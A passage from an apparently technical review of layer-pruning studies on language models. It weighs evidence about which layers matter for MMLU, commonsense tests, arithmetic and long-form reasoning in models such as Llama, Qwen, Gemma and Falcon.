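The three Llama-2 models fit the knowledge proposition. Their scores collapsed only after they had lost nearly all of their late layers and the removal reached well into the middle third. Mistral is a borderline case. Phi-2 and the two Qwen models collapsed after losing a block small enough to fit inside the last third. Some of the Qwen models' shallow layers also change the residual stream very little, so the distance measure may have selected shallow blocks for removal. Gromov and colleagues think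 this explains the Qwen models' early collapse. Phi-2's early collapse is harder to reconcile with the proposition.

Even in Llama-2, the experiment cannot show that the layers at the edge of the removed block are the important ones. A model that fails without layers 16 to 31 might depend on layer 16 in particular, or 16 layers might be too many to remove. The second is a serious possibility because removing neighbouring layers together does more damage than the total from removing each one alone.

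The loss helps to separate these possibilities, but only in the fine-tuned models. Without fine-tuning, each model's loss jumped towards that of uniform guessing at about the same point as its MMLU score collapsed, so the model was failing at text prediction as well as the exam. With fine-tuning, the loss rose slowly and almost linearly, with no jump where MMLU collapsed. In Llama-2-70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. The remaining 16 layers could still predict web text fairly well, although the MMLU score had fallen to guessing level after far fewer layers were removed.

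This comparison favours the loss, however, because the repair trains the model on what the loss measures. The repair uses a few hundred million tokens of web text, which train the remaining layers mostly in ordinary prediction and very little in answering exam questions. The smooth curve therefore shows what the remaining layers can relearn, which may differ from what the removed layers did. The repair can even improve one score at the expense of the other. Gromov and colleagues fine-tuned with small added matrices whose rank limits how much the model can change. In Mistral-7B, lowering the rank generally improved MMLU but worsened the loss on C4.

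### What the collapse says about stored facts

Gromov and colleagues interpret the collapse as the point at which the model loses essential knowledge, but its suddenness is a reason to doubt this. Suppose a model scores 65%, 40 points above guessing, and ten layers each store a tenth of the facts it uses. Removing those layers one at a time would lower the score by about 4 points each time. A score that stays near 65% and then drops to 25% within a few layers fits better with the loss of a step needed to answer every question, or with layers that compensate for one another until too few are left.

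BoolQ scores collapsed similarly. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage that contains the answer, so it requires much less knowledge from training. If removing the same layers ruins scores on both tests, those layers probably did something both tests require. This evidence is not strong, because Su and colleagues found that pruning can move BoolQ scores by 20 points or more just by changing how readily a model answers "yes".

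Whether the late layers of Llama-2-70B seem unnecessary depends heavily on whether the model is fine-tuned after they are removed. In a simpler experiment, Gromov and colleagues removed the layers immediately before the last one instead of measuring distances to choose them. Without fine-tuning, MMLU accuracy quickly fell to near guessing as layers were removed. With fine-tuning, the results were close to those of the distance-based method. Gromov and colleagues argue that fine-tuning repaired the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the model meet and did not teach it new knowledge. If so, the removed layers did not hold the knowledge that MMLU needs, but the last layer still needed input in the form they produced.

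In Llama-2-7B, removing shallow or random layers lowered MMLU scores more than removing the block with the smallest distance. This is weak evidence about knowledge because either method can remove critical layers.

### Choosing layers by loss or by WinoGrande

Sreenivas and colleagues compared two criteria for choosing which layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B, where the first and last layers matter most for the loss. Removing the 16 layers that raised the loss least, wherever they were, gave a lower loss than removing a contiguous block, but left WinoGrande accuracy at 0.50, the level expected from guessing. Removing layers 16 to 31 as a block left accuracy at 0.595.

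They picked that block because it did best on WinoGrande, so luck may have inflated its score a little. There are 17 ways to cut 16 adjacent layers out of 32. If all 17 pruned models were guessing, the best score would average about 52.5%, assuming independent scores with a standard error of 1.4 points. The real score is well above that. The block also kept its advantage over the layers chosen by loss while the pruned models were retrained to match the intact model's predictions.

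The result shows that a set of layers can matter little for the loss but be essential for another test. It does not show that the essential layers are in the middle, because layers 16 to 31 include six middle layers and ten late ones. And WinoGrande tests common sense, not learned facts. After retraining on 94 billion tokens, the model without layers 16 to 31 scored 58.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for the intact model, but the remaining layers could have relearned many facts during that much training.

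### MMLU under different selection objectives

Su and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the knowledge proposition. They removed the same number of layers from the same model in several ways, applied the same kind of linear repair each time, and tested each resulting model on 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject.

Two selection methods use cosine scores. One removes the individual layers with the lowest Block Influence, and the other removes the block of consecutive layers with the smallest cosine distance. Each remaining method searches for the layers whose removal, after repair, least harms one score: perplexity on WikiText, performance on five commonsense and science tests, or the probability of the correct letter on 285 separate MMLU questions. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25%.

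| Model (intact score) | Layers removed | Block Influence | Cosine block | WikiText | Five tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (63.5) | 7 of 28 | 36.1 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 26.7 | 31.3 |
| | 10 of 28 | 23.8 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B (60.6) | 8 of 34 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 36.3 | 53.0 |
| | 13 of 34 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (68.4) | 8 of 32 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 27.0 | 48.4 | 67.6 |
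| | 12 of 32 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 31.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-14B (80.8) | 10 of 40 | 68.4 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 37.5 | 75.1 |
| | 15 of 40 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (83.5) | 16 of 64 | not run | 24.1 | 52.4 | 57.6 | not run |
| | 24 of 64 | not run | 24.7 | 26.0 | 31.2 | not run |

The contrast is clearest in the opening comparison, where eight layers are removed from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the layers selected on WikiText gives lower perplexity but leaves the MMLU score near chance, while removing the deep block selected by Block Influence preserves almost all of the original score. According to Su and colleagues, the WikiText selection removes middle layers that barely affect perplexity but that MMLU depends on.

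The MMLU selection confirms this. The search could have removed middle layers, but it removed deep ones, and the model still scored 67.6%. That is practically the same as the 67.1% from Block Influence, which uses no exam questions, given a standard error of about 0.9 points on each score. Both are close to the intact model's 68.4%.

Qwen3-14B gives similar results with a quarter of its layers removed. The WikiText selection scores 24.7%, the deep block selected by Block Influence 68.4%, and the MMLU selection 75.1%. A search that minimises WikiText perplexity without taking the repair into account gives nearly the same low scores, 28.4% in Llama and 25.9% in Qwen3-14B, so the failures are not specific to one search method.

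Across the models tested, perplexity was 1.7 to 4.9 times as high after the selection that protects MMLU scores as after the WikiText selection.

### Whether the models had forgotten how to answer

A pruned model could score 25% because it no longer answers with a letter. To check this, Su and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D. The total was 0.999 for the intact models. It was still 0.80 to 0.93 for Llama and Qwen3-14B after the two perplexity-based searches had removed a quarter of the layers.

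They also checked whether the models simply repeated one letter. The most frequent letter accounted for at most 56% of any model's answers, which is a substantial bias. But if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model with that bias can still score up to 69%, with 25% from questions where it gives that letter and 44% from the rest. The bias alone therefore does not force the score down to 27%.

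Removing the contiguous block of ten layers from Qwen3-14B made the model fail at the answer format. It put only 0.06 of its probability on the four letters and answered A to 80% of the questions, so its score of 23.4% is weak evidence about which layers knowledge depends on.

The check does not rule out that the models still knew the right answers but could no longer match them to their letters. They would then put nearly all their probability on the four letters and still do no better than guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* traces this matching step to attention heads in layers 16 and 17, counting from 0, both in the middle third. Removing those layers would produce the combination that Su and colleagues observed.

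### Two science tests that disagree

If the WikiText selection removed the layers that store facts, scores on other tests of facts should fall too. ARC-Easy is a good comparison because its scoring does not involve answer letters. The next table shows the fraction of the intact model's margin over guessing that remains, which is one minus the relevance score defined earlier.

The "deep" columns are for the layers selected by Block Influence. In PIQA, the model has to pick which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.

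| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, deep | Llama-3.1-8B, WikiText | Qwen3-14B, deep | Qwen3-14B, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 97% | 5% | 78% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 91% | 19% | 48% | 11% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| ARC-Easy | 63% | 64% | 37% | 65% |
| HellaSwag | 68% | 71% | 49% | about 68% |
| PIQA | 63% | 72% | 34% | 69% |

In Llama, the choice of which eight layers to remove makes no difference to ARC-Easy. In Qwen3-14B, the two science-related tests give opposite results. Without the deep layers, the model scores 68.4% on MMLU and 46.8% on ARC-Easy. Without the layers selected by WikiText perplexity, it scores 24.7% on MMLU and 62.9% on ARC-Easy. If this second removal had erased the model's factual knowledge, the model should not still answer most easy science questions correctly.

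Differences in question difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, but the evidence is mixed. MMLU covers professional and university subjects, and a model might store obscure facts in different layers from familiar ones. ARC-Challenge partly supports this idea, since in Llama the deep removal preserves more of its margin. WinoGrande counts against it, because it requires no obscure facts and yet its results are closer to MMLU's than ARC-Challenge's are. The tests that depend most on these middle layers are therefore not the ones that depend most on learned facts.

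Kim and colleagues found a similar grouping without any repair. They removed seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the layers either by perplexity on C4 or by how much more probable right answers were than wrong ones on commonsense questions, and used seven search methods with each criterion. The table gives their average results in percent.

| Test | Intact | Chosen by perplexity | Chosen by commonsense questions |
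|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 74.6 | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.9 | 35.1 | 41.1 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 82.5 | 61.0 | 57.7 |
| PIQA | 81.1 | 73.9 | 69.9 |

Every model in the last column's group scored higher on WinoGrande than every model in the perplexity group, though the closest two scores were only slightly apart. Some searches found the same layers, so the 14 results are not all independent. The groups also differed greatly in perplexity. In one search, selecting layers using commonsense questions gave a WikiText perplexity of 1,292 and a WinoGrande accuracy of 63.0%. The same search using perplexity as the objective gave a perplexity of 13.1 and an accuracy of 56.9%.

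This experiment is weaker evidence about where the important layers are. The perplexity selection concentrated on adjacent layers in the middle and later parts of the stack, while the commonsense selection was more scattered. Kim and colleagues changed both the data and the objective, so either could account for the different choices. They did not test on MMLU.

TriviaQA tests factual recall without giving the model any options to choose from. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports how removing single layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B affects performance on this test. Even the most damaging removals lowered performance by only 10–30%, compared with 60–80% on mathematical tests. A maximum drop of 30% is surprisingly low, given how often other researchers find that the first layers are critical. The results show no single middle layer on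 which factual recall depends, but recall could depend on several layers together, and removing a group of them might lower performance much more.

### Models that do not fit the pattern

In Gemma-3-4B, the deep-layer advantage seen in Llama does not appear. With eight of 34 layers removed, both cosine methods select the same layers and leave the MMLU score at 24.1%, slightly below that of the WikiText selection. The pruned model still scores 53.6% on ARC-Easy. Removing the eight layers selected using MMLU leaves the MMLU score at 53.0%, compared with 60.6% for the intact model, so the number of layers removed does not explain the drop to 24.1%. Selecting layers by perplexity or cosine does not find those eight. If the layers that the cosine methods removed were late ones, this result is a counterexample to the knowledge proposition.

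Qwen3-14B follows the pattern with ten layers removed but not with 15. With 15 removed, Block Influence leaves an MMLU score of 24.6% and a perplexity of 266, so the model is badly damaged overall. The contiguous block gives a much lower perplexity, 43.3, but its MMLU score is also at guessing level. The MMLU selection still keeps 53.3%. The last third of a 40-layer model has only 13 layers, so removing 15 means taking at least two from the early or middle thirds. The first two failures could come from losing particular middle layers or from losing too many layers overall, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

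The MMLU score can also depend heavily on exactly which ten layers are removed. In Qwen3-14B, the two cosine methods left similar perplexities, 48.2 and 41.9, but the MMLU scores were 68.4% and 23.4%. Describing the removed layers only as "deep" can therefore hide a large difference in how their removal affects MMLU.

Choosing which layers to remove so as to protect perplexity does not always destroy exam performance. After the WikiText selection removes 16 of its 64 layers, Qwen3.8-27B scores 52.4% on MMLU and keeps almost half of its margin over guessing. Llama and Qwen3-14B kept almost none of theirs under the same selection method. Qwen3.8-27B is the largest of the models and the least like the others. Three-quarters of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all of them directly.

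One possible reason is that removing layers damaged the larger model less in every respect. Removing a quarter of its layers by WikiText perplexity raised its loss by 0.28 nats, compared with 0.50 for Llama. With 24 layers removed, its loss was 0.46 nats higher and its MMLU score had fallen to 26.0%. The cosine method selected the first layers as the contiguous block in this model, so there is no comparison between middle and late layers, and the 27B results neither confirm nor contradict the proposition.

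The MMLU column does not show the best possible result. With seven layers removed from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, Block Influence scores 36.1% and the MMLU selection only 31.3%. The search removes one layer at a time and never puts one back, so it can miss a better combination. With ten layers removed from this model, or 13 from Gemma, every method scores within about three points of guessing, so differences between the methods mean little.

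### Removing one component from each third

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* describes a test that matches the wording of the proposition more closely, because it divides a model into thirds. The model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, is small and has 36 layers, each with attention and a Mamba-2 component side by side. The researchers switched off one of the two components in 12 layers at a time and did not repair the model afterward.

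| Component switched off | Third | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56.8% | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Mamba-2 | Early | 25.5% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| | Middle | 45.4% | 59.2% | 45.7% |
| | Late | 53.8% | 67.6% | 48.5% |
| Attention | Early | 27.8% | 24.4% | 44.2% |
| | Middle | 44.1% | 55.5% | 41.2% |
| | Late | 55.3% | 65.9% | 49.2% |

The middle third matters more for MMLU than the late third, whichever component is missing. Scores fall by 11.4 and 12.7 points for the middle third, and by 3.0 and 1.5 points for the late third. With 2,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference between the thirds is much larger than the noise. The order is the same on ARC-Challenge.

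But the first third of the layers matters most. Without the Mamba-2 components there, the model scores close to chance on all three tests, which suggests a general failure. Switching off early attention instead lowers MMLU almost to chance and ARC-Challenge slightly below it, but HellaSwag keeps nearly three-quarters of its margin over chance. The model can still judge which ending suits a description, so losing early attention does not simply cause a general breakdown.

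Early attention in Falcon affects some tests far more than others. This challenges the decision to leave early layers out of the comparison. That decision assumes that removing them only shows that the model has stopped working. The difference between tests could arise even if early layers don't store facts, because early attention also helps combine tokens into words and phrases, and exam questions may depend on this more than everyday descriptions do.

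HellaSwag also depends more on the middle third of the layers than on the late third, so this pattern is not unique to knowledge tests. The researchers switched off only part of each layer in a model with half a billion parameters, so scores may fall by different amounts when whole layers are removed from larger models.

### Which version of the proposition survives

The evidence supports a claim about only one exam, MMLU, and only in some models. When about a quarter of the layers are removed from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B and a linear repair is applied, MMLU accuracy depends far more on certain middle layers than on an equal number of late ones. The Llama-2 results are compatible with this. In Falcon, under a milder ablation, the middle layers also matter more for MMLU than the late ones, but less than the early ones.

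Late layers are dispensable for MMLU when something compensates for the change in the vectors that the last layer receives. Without that compensation, removing the layers just before the last one from Llama-2-70B soon reduced its score to nearly the level of random guessing.

The proposition must also be limited to "certain middle layers" because the WikiText selection gives a biased sample of the middle third. It picks the layers that matter least for perplexity, and these turn out to matter for MMLU. Other middle layers could be unimportant for both. A more direct test would remove one block of eight layers at a time, from every position in the stack, repair each pruned model in the same way, and measure both MMLU and perplexity. If the proposition holds generally, the MMLU score should be lowest when the removed block is in the middle, excluding blocks that contain critical layers.

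The broader claim about knowledge tasks does not hold as originally stated. Qwen3-14B scores higher on ARC-Easy without the layers it needs for MMLU than without its deep layers. Removing the layers needed for MMLU also sharply lowers WinoGrande scores, although WinoGrande tests little factual knowledge. Gemma's results may contradict even the claim about MMLU. The middle layers of Llama and Qwen3-14B could supply knowledge that MMLU requires and ARC-Easy does not, but they could equally supply the ability to connect an answer with its letter.

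## How the task and the answer format change the map

The MMLU results don't show whether certain middle layers supply facts or only match an answer to its letter. One way to find out is to keep the questions the same and change how the model has to answer them.

### One exam, three ways of marking

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each pruned model on MMLU in three ways. Two used likelihood scoring, and the third, generation scoring, had the model write out its answer. Under likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when they removed one of the earliest layers, but under generation scoring it also fell substantially when they removed a middle or deep layer.

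The questions required the same facts each time, so layers that matter only for written answers must contribute something other than those facts. Song and colleagues suggest that these layers help with multi-step reasoning and consistency over long stretches of text. A simpler possibility is that some pruned models wrote answers the marking program could not read, which accuracy alone cannot distinguish from wrong answers.

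Su and colleagues reduced Llama's MMLU score to the level of guessing by removing eight specific middle layers at once. Middle layers may compensate for one another when only one is missing, which would explain why the likelihood results differ.

Requiring a model to write its answer does not by itself make the middle layers critical. The TriviaQA experiment in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* also used written answers, and no single layer stood out. The scoring accepted any response that contained the correct answer, so a pruned model lost few points for format.

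In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, which tests the writing of short programs, dropped sharply when particular layers were removed. Scores on XSUM, a summarization task, stayed largely stable, except where the removal made the model's text repetitive in general. All three tasks require written answers, so the difference comes from the task rather than the answer format.

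### Tests without written answers

Song and colleagues also used likelihood scoring on several other tests of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing early layers lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points on one measure and 50 on another, while removing middle or late layers made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly. In key-value retrieval, the model has to find the value paired with a given key in the prompt. Removing one of the first few layers lowered its score by up to 80 points, but removing any one of the later layers left it almost perfect.

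Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers. Neither test supports the claim about knowledge, because HellaSwag requires few learned facts and the retrieval task supplies the information in the prompt. The claim about retrieval is also doubtful, because removing the first layers damages almost everything a model does.

LLaMA-1 7B, an older and weaker model, gives better evidence. Removing layer 8 or 10 also reduced its retrieval accuracy noticeably, although the model should otherwise have kept working. Song and colleagues then disabled the attention heads in those layers one at a time. Disabling any one of a few heads in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points, and the heads in layer 10 had a weaker effect. So retrieval in this model depends partly on particular heads well beyond the first layers.

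The same paper also tested Llama-3.1-8B on science questions with and without a supporting passage. The passage raised accuracy whichever layer was removed, and it reduced the damage from most removals, with the largest benefit when a middle or deeper layer was missing. Those layers may help to recall facts that the passage supplies. The passage could also have produced this result by making the questions easier, since the model can tolerate more error on an easier question before its answer changes.

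MathQA is a set of multiple-choice math problems. Removing early layers lowered Llama's accuracy by at most 6 points, or 8 by the second measure, and removing some middle layers also lowered it. These losses are much smaller than those on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. The comparison is not quite fair, because Llama's MathQA accuracy was close to chance to begin with and could not fall far.

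### Where removing one layer ruins arithmetic

GSM8K produces some of the sharpest peaks on any layer-importance map. The table lists the layers that stand out, numbered from 0. The first two rows come from *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning*, and the last from Song and colleagues.

| Model | Layers in the stack | Layers that stand out | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | late |
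| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 and 18 | middle |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6, 23 and 35 | early, middle and late |

Gromov et al. and Song et al. both associate reasoning with deeper layers. That holds for Qwen2.5-7B but not for Llama. Song et al.'s own Llama results also contradict their summary, because removing shallow and middle layers hurt GSM8K performance most. Where the important layers are depends on the model at least as much as on the task.

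The pruned models' mistakes suggest that those layers help carry out arithmetic rather than choose which operation to perform. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' examples, a pruned model had to work out how many eggs some chickens lay in a week. It correctly calculated that there were 32 chickens and set up 32 × 6, but gave the product as 364 instead of 192.

Removing a layer often left fluency unaffected. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the models repeated four-token sequences, and found that early and late layers mattered most for avoiding repetition. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely normal near the layers whose removal lowered GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores most. In Mistral, removing layer 24 sharply increased repetition but didn't lower scores, because the model gave a valid answer first and then rambled.

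Removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B also caused many more unbalanced brackets in code. Matching brackets hardly counts as reasoning, yet it depends on the same layer as the arithmetic. This kind of layer may perform exact operations that many kinds of problems require, such as calculating a digit or tracking which brackets are still open. If so, calling it a reasoning layer would be misleading, because the model could still plan a solution without it.

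### Layer 35 of Qwen3-8B

Song and colleagues' most striking evidence for reasoning in deep layers comes from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. They tested the model on GSM8K with one or four worked examples in the prompt, and layer 35 was among the layers whose removal reduced accuracy most, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Disabling a single attention head in that layer lowered accuracy by about 60 points for certain heads, which they call "reasoning heads", but made little difference for most of the 32.

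Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so layer 35 is the last if numbering starts at 0 and the second to last if it starts at 1. Song and colleagues call it the final layer, but they also use that term for layer 30 of a 32-layer Llama model.

The last layer is an unlikely place for multi-step reasoning. Only the final normalisation and the final matrix come after it, so its output at each position serves only to choose the next token. Later positions cannot read that output, because attention in the last layer reads the layer's input. What the layer computes can therefore affect the next step of a solution only through the token the model writes.

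A head in the last layer could copy a number from the question, select the right digit, or help the model stop at the right point. Removing that head would then spoil written solutions even if the earlier layers had worked out the problem correctly. The MMLU results fit this explanation. Under likelihood scoring, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell mainly when its earliest layers were removed, so it could still rank the options correctly without its last layer. But MMLU requires less calculation than GSM8K, so this evidence is indirect.

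A better test would give the model without layer 35 solutions written by the intact model. If it then assigned a high probability to the correct final number, but failed when it had to generate its own solution, the layer would matter for producing the steps. If it failed to rank the correct number above plausible wrong ones even with the intact model's solution, the problem would go beyond format and stopping.

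### Whether distillation moves the important layers

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to give Llama-3.1-8B some of the reasoning ability of its much larger R1 model. Song and colleagues compared the original and distilled versions on GSM8K and concluded that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers. The distilled model scored higher, and removing deep layers lowered its accuracy slightly less. But in both versions, removing certain shallow or middle layers lowered accuracy by 60 points or more.

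Disabling single heads in the distilled model lowered the score much less, by about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. Song and colleagues interpret these losses as signs of specialised reasoning heads. The two smaller losses could easily be due to chance, because a score of 75% has a standard error of 1.2 points even on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and each loss is among the largest of 32.

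*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning* tests four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one distilled from R1, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers stood out as important in nearly every version, on both GSM8K and a harder set of 500 competition problems, and at all five levels of difficulty. This consistency is stronger evidence than a slight difference between two curves, and it suggests that distillation does not change which layers are important.

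Song and colleagues also exchanged parts of the two Llama models. When they put one layer's attention output matrix from the original into the distilled model, accuracy fell by at most 6 points, with the largest losses in early and middle layers. Putting a matrix from the distilled model into the original raised accuracy slightly in the middle layers. When they replaced the distilled model's matrices cumulatively, the first few replacements lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. That loss may come partly from combining matrices that were not trained together.

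These exchanges could also miss much of what distillation changed, because they leave the MLPs unchanged. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning*, skipping only the MLP of layer 18 in the instruction-trained Llama did about as much damage as skipping the whole layer, while skipping only that layer's attention had little effect.

### How errors compound in a long answer

An ablation that slightly damages each step of a solution can do great damage to the final answer. If a solution has n steps, each step is correct with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, then

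P(correct answer) = p^n.

| Probability that each step is correct | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |

An extra error on one step in 25 lowers the score by 18 points in the short solution and nearly to zero in the long one. Mistakes cannot accumulate this way in a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer.

An example from *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning* shows how this happens. The question is how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at a rate of 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found that this is 0.4 pages per minute. It then calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 minutes instead of 300, and converted that to 30 hours instead of 40. The correct answer is 5 hours. The second mistake did not affect the mark, because the first had already made the answer wrong.

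The formula leaves out two effects. A model can correct its mistakes as it writes, which makes long answers more reliable than the formula implies. But each mistake also becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the answer, which can make further mistakes more likely.

Gromov and colleagues asked whether deep layers matter for reasoning or for any answer that requires many tokens. They removed increasingly large blocks of layers from Llama-2-70B and tested it on GSM8K, HellaSwag and a chain-of-thought version of MMLU, in which the model writes an explanation before its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. The chain-of-thought MMLU score stayed fairly flat over a wide range of removals, much like the ordinary MMLU score. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter for reasoning rather than for long answers as such.

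The result counts against the idea that a pruned model fails whenever it has to write at length. It is weaker evidence against the idea that errors compound. The intact model scored only about 43% with a chain of thought, compared with 69% without one, so pruning could lower the score by only 18 points before it reached the level of guessing, instead of 44. The questions the model still got right may have been the ones that needed little explanation. A false sentence in an explanation also doesn't necessarily change which letter the model picks, whereas most steps in a GSM8K solution use the result of an earlier one.

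Compounding cannot explain why the HellaSwag score fell immediately, because the model writes nothing on that test. HellaSwag compares the probabilities of whole phrases of ordinary text, so its score may follow the loss, which rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed layers.

To test arithmetic without a long answer, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, all with single-digit answers, and checked only whether the first answer token was right. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama lowered both the probability of the correct digit and the accuracy. These losses cannot come from mistakes that accumulate over many tokens. The layers around the middle are needed for the calculation itself, and a long solution adds more chances to fail.

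### Longer thinking and repeated attempts

Recent models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so compounding could matter even more for them. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and let it generate between 512 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. They tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and had another language model grade the answers so that format would not affect the scores.

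Qwen3-8B still improved with longer reasoning when one layer was removed, but with two or three removed, its accuracy was much lower and levelled off. A smaller model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. Removing one layer greatly reduced the benefit of longer reasoning, and with two removed, longer reasoning made no difference or even lowered accuracy.

The pruned models often repeated themselves, and extra tokens are of little use to a model stuck in a loop. In one problem, s1.1-7B with one layer removed found the right prime number, 17, and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility. In another, it found the correct candidate but kept returning to cases it had already rejected.

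Wang and colleagues also allowed up to 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Random slips should therefore matter much less when the model gets many attempts. But with two or more layers missing, the pruned model still did substantially worse than the intact one. It had probably become almost unable to solve some of the problems, rather than just making random slips in long answers. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

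In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B by Block Influence. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME score collapsed after the first removal and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The contrast is partly due to AIME being harder and less open to guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which is multiple choice, but almost nothing on AIME, where the model has to produce a number.

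### What further training restores

If the lost ability only involved format, a little fine-tuning should restore it. Shrestha and colleagues used Block Influence to choose a quarter of the layers to remove, then fine-tuned the pruned models on the intact models' answers to general instructions. The table shows each score as a share of the intact model's. In MBPP+, the model writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language.

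| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| ARC-Easy | 82% | 92% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 26% | 76% | 40% |
| HumanEval+ | 39% | 63% | 51% |
| MBPP+ | 30% | 39% | 72% |
| XSUM | 88% | 75% | 7% |

Percentages like these make multiple-choice results look better than they are, because random guessing would preserve over a third of Llama's MMLU score but none of its GSM8K score. Correcting for guessing barely changes Llama's 98% on MMLU, so the gap between its MMLU and GSM8K results is real.

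Mistral's summarization results do not fit a simple division between reasoning and other tasks. Most single-layer removals did little damage to XSUM scores, but Mistral kept only 7% of its score after losing a quarter of its layers, far less than it kept in mathematics or programming. The ability to write a usable answer can therefore fail separately from the ability to calculate. One possible cause is the scoring method. Summaries are usually scored on the words they share with a reference summary, so a model that rambles after a good summary could lose much of its score.

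Shrestha and colleagues also fine-tuned pruned models on GSM8K training problems. Qwen's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the intact model. Llama reached 51.5% (79.3% intact) and Mistral 11.3% (46.1% intact). Training on the general instructions in the table above worked better for these two, bringing Llama back to about 60% and Mistral to about 18%. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral further, to 28.5%, before longer training made it worse. How much a pruned model recovers therefore depends heavily on the training method.

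Training a pruned model for much longer restores some abilities more than others. Sreenivas and colleagues removed half the layers of a Llama model and trained it on 94 billion tokens, after which it scored 58.7% on MMLU, about nine-tenths of the original score. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned this model further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original score. Its accuracy on the one-token arithmetic problems, which had dropped from 58% to 13% after pruning, also did not recover. Sreenivas and colleagues obtained better results with additional training on mathematics and code, so the damage is not necessarily permanent.

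Taghibakhshi and colleagues found the same division in Nemotron-H 8B. They removed between 4 and 26 of its 52 sublayers, starting with those whose removal changed the predictions least, and then trained each pruned model on 126 billion tokens to match the original's predictions. Scores on core knowledge tests hardly changed, but mathematics and programming scores fell, significantly so once fewer than 44 sublayers remained.

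One explanation is that the removed sublayers had performed the calculations. Another is that calculation needs many sublayers, wherever they are in the model. As the model processes a token, each sublayer can use only the results of earlier sublayers, so removing some leaves room for fewer successive operations. Recalling a fact may take fewer operations than calculating.

A narrower version of the model, with all 52 sublayers but about half of the original's parameters, gives the second explanation some support. Its GSM8K score fell from 77.9% to 69.6%, but its score on HumanEval, a version of the programming test with fewer checks, rose from 57.3% to 59.8%. Taghibakhshi and colleagues trained this model on three times as many tokens as the shortened ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. When they compared 4-billion-parameter versions after an equally short period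 of training, the narrow model had a loss of 1.38 nats and the one with half of the sublayers had a loss of 1.53.

### A layer is redundant only for a given objective

Researchers often call a layer redundant as though this were a fixed property of the model. Kim and colleagues argue that it depends on the selection objective. If S is a set of M layers and L(S) is the chosen measure of damage after removing them, the best set is

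S* = the set of M layers with the smallest L(S).

S* can change with the measure or with the text on which the measure is calculated. A layer is redundant for one objective if it belongs to S* for that objective, but it may be essential for another.

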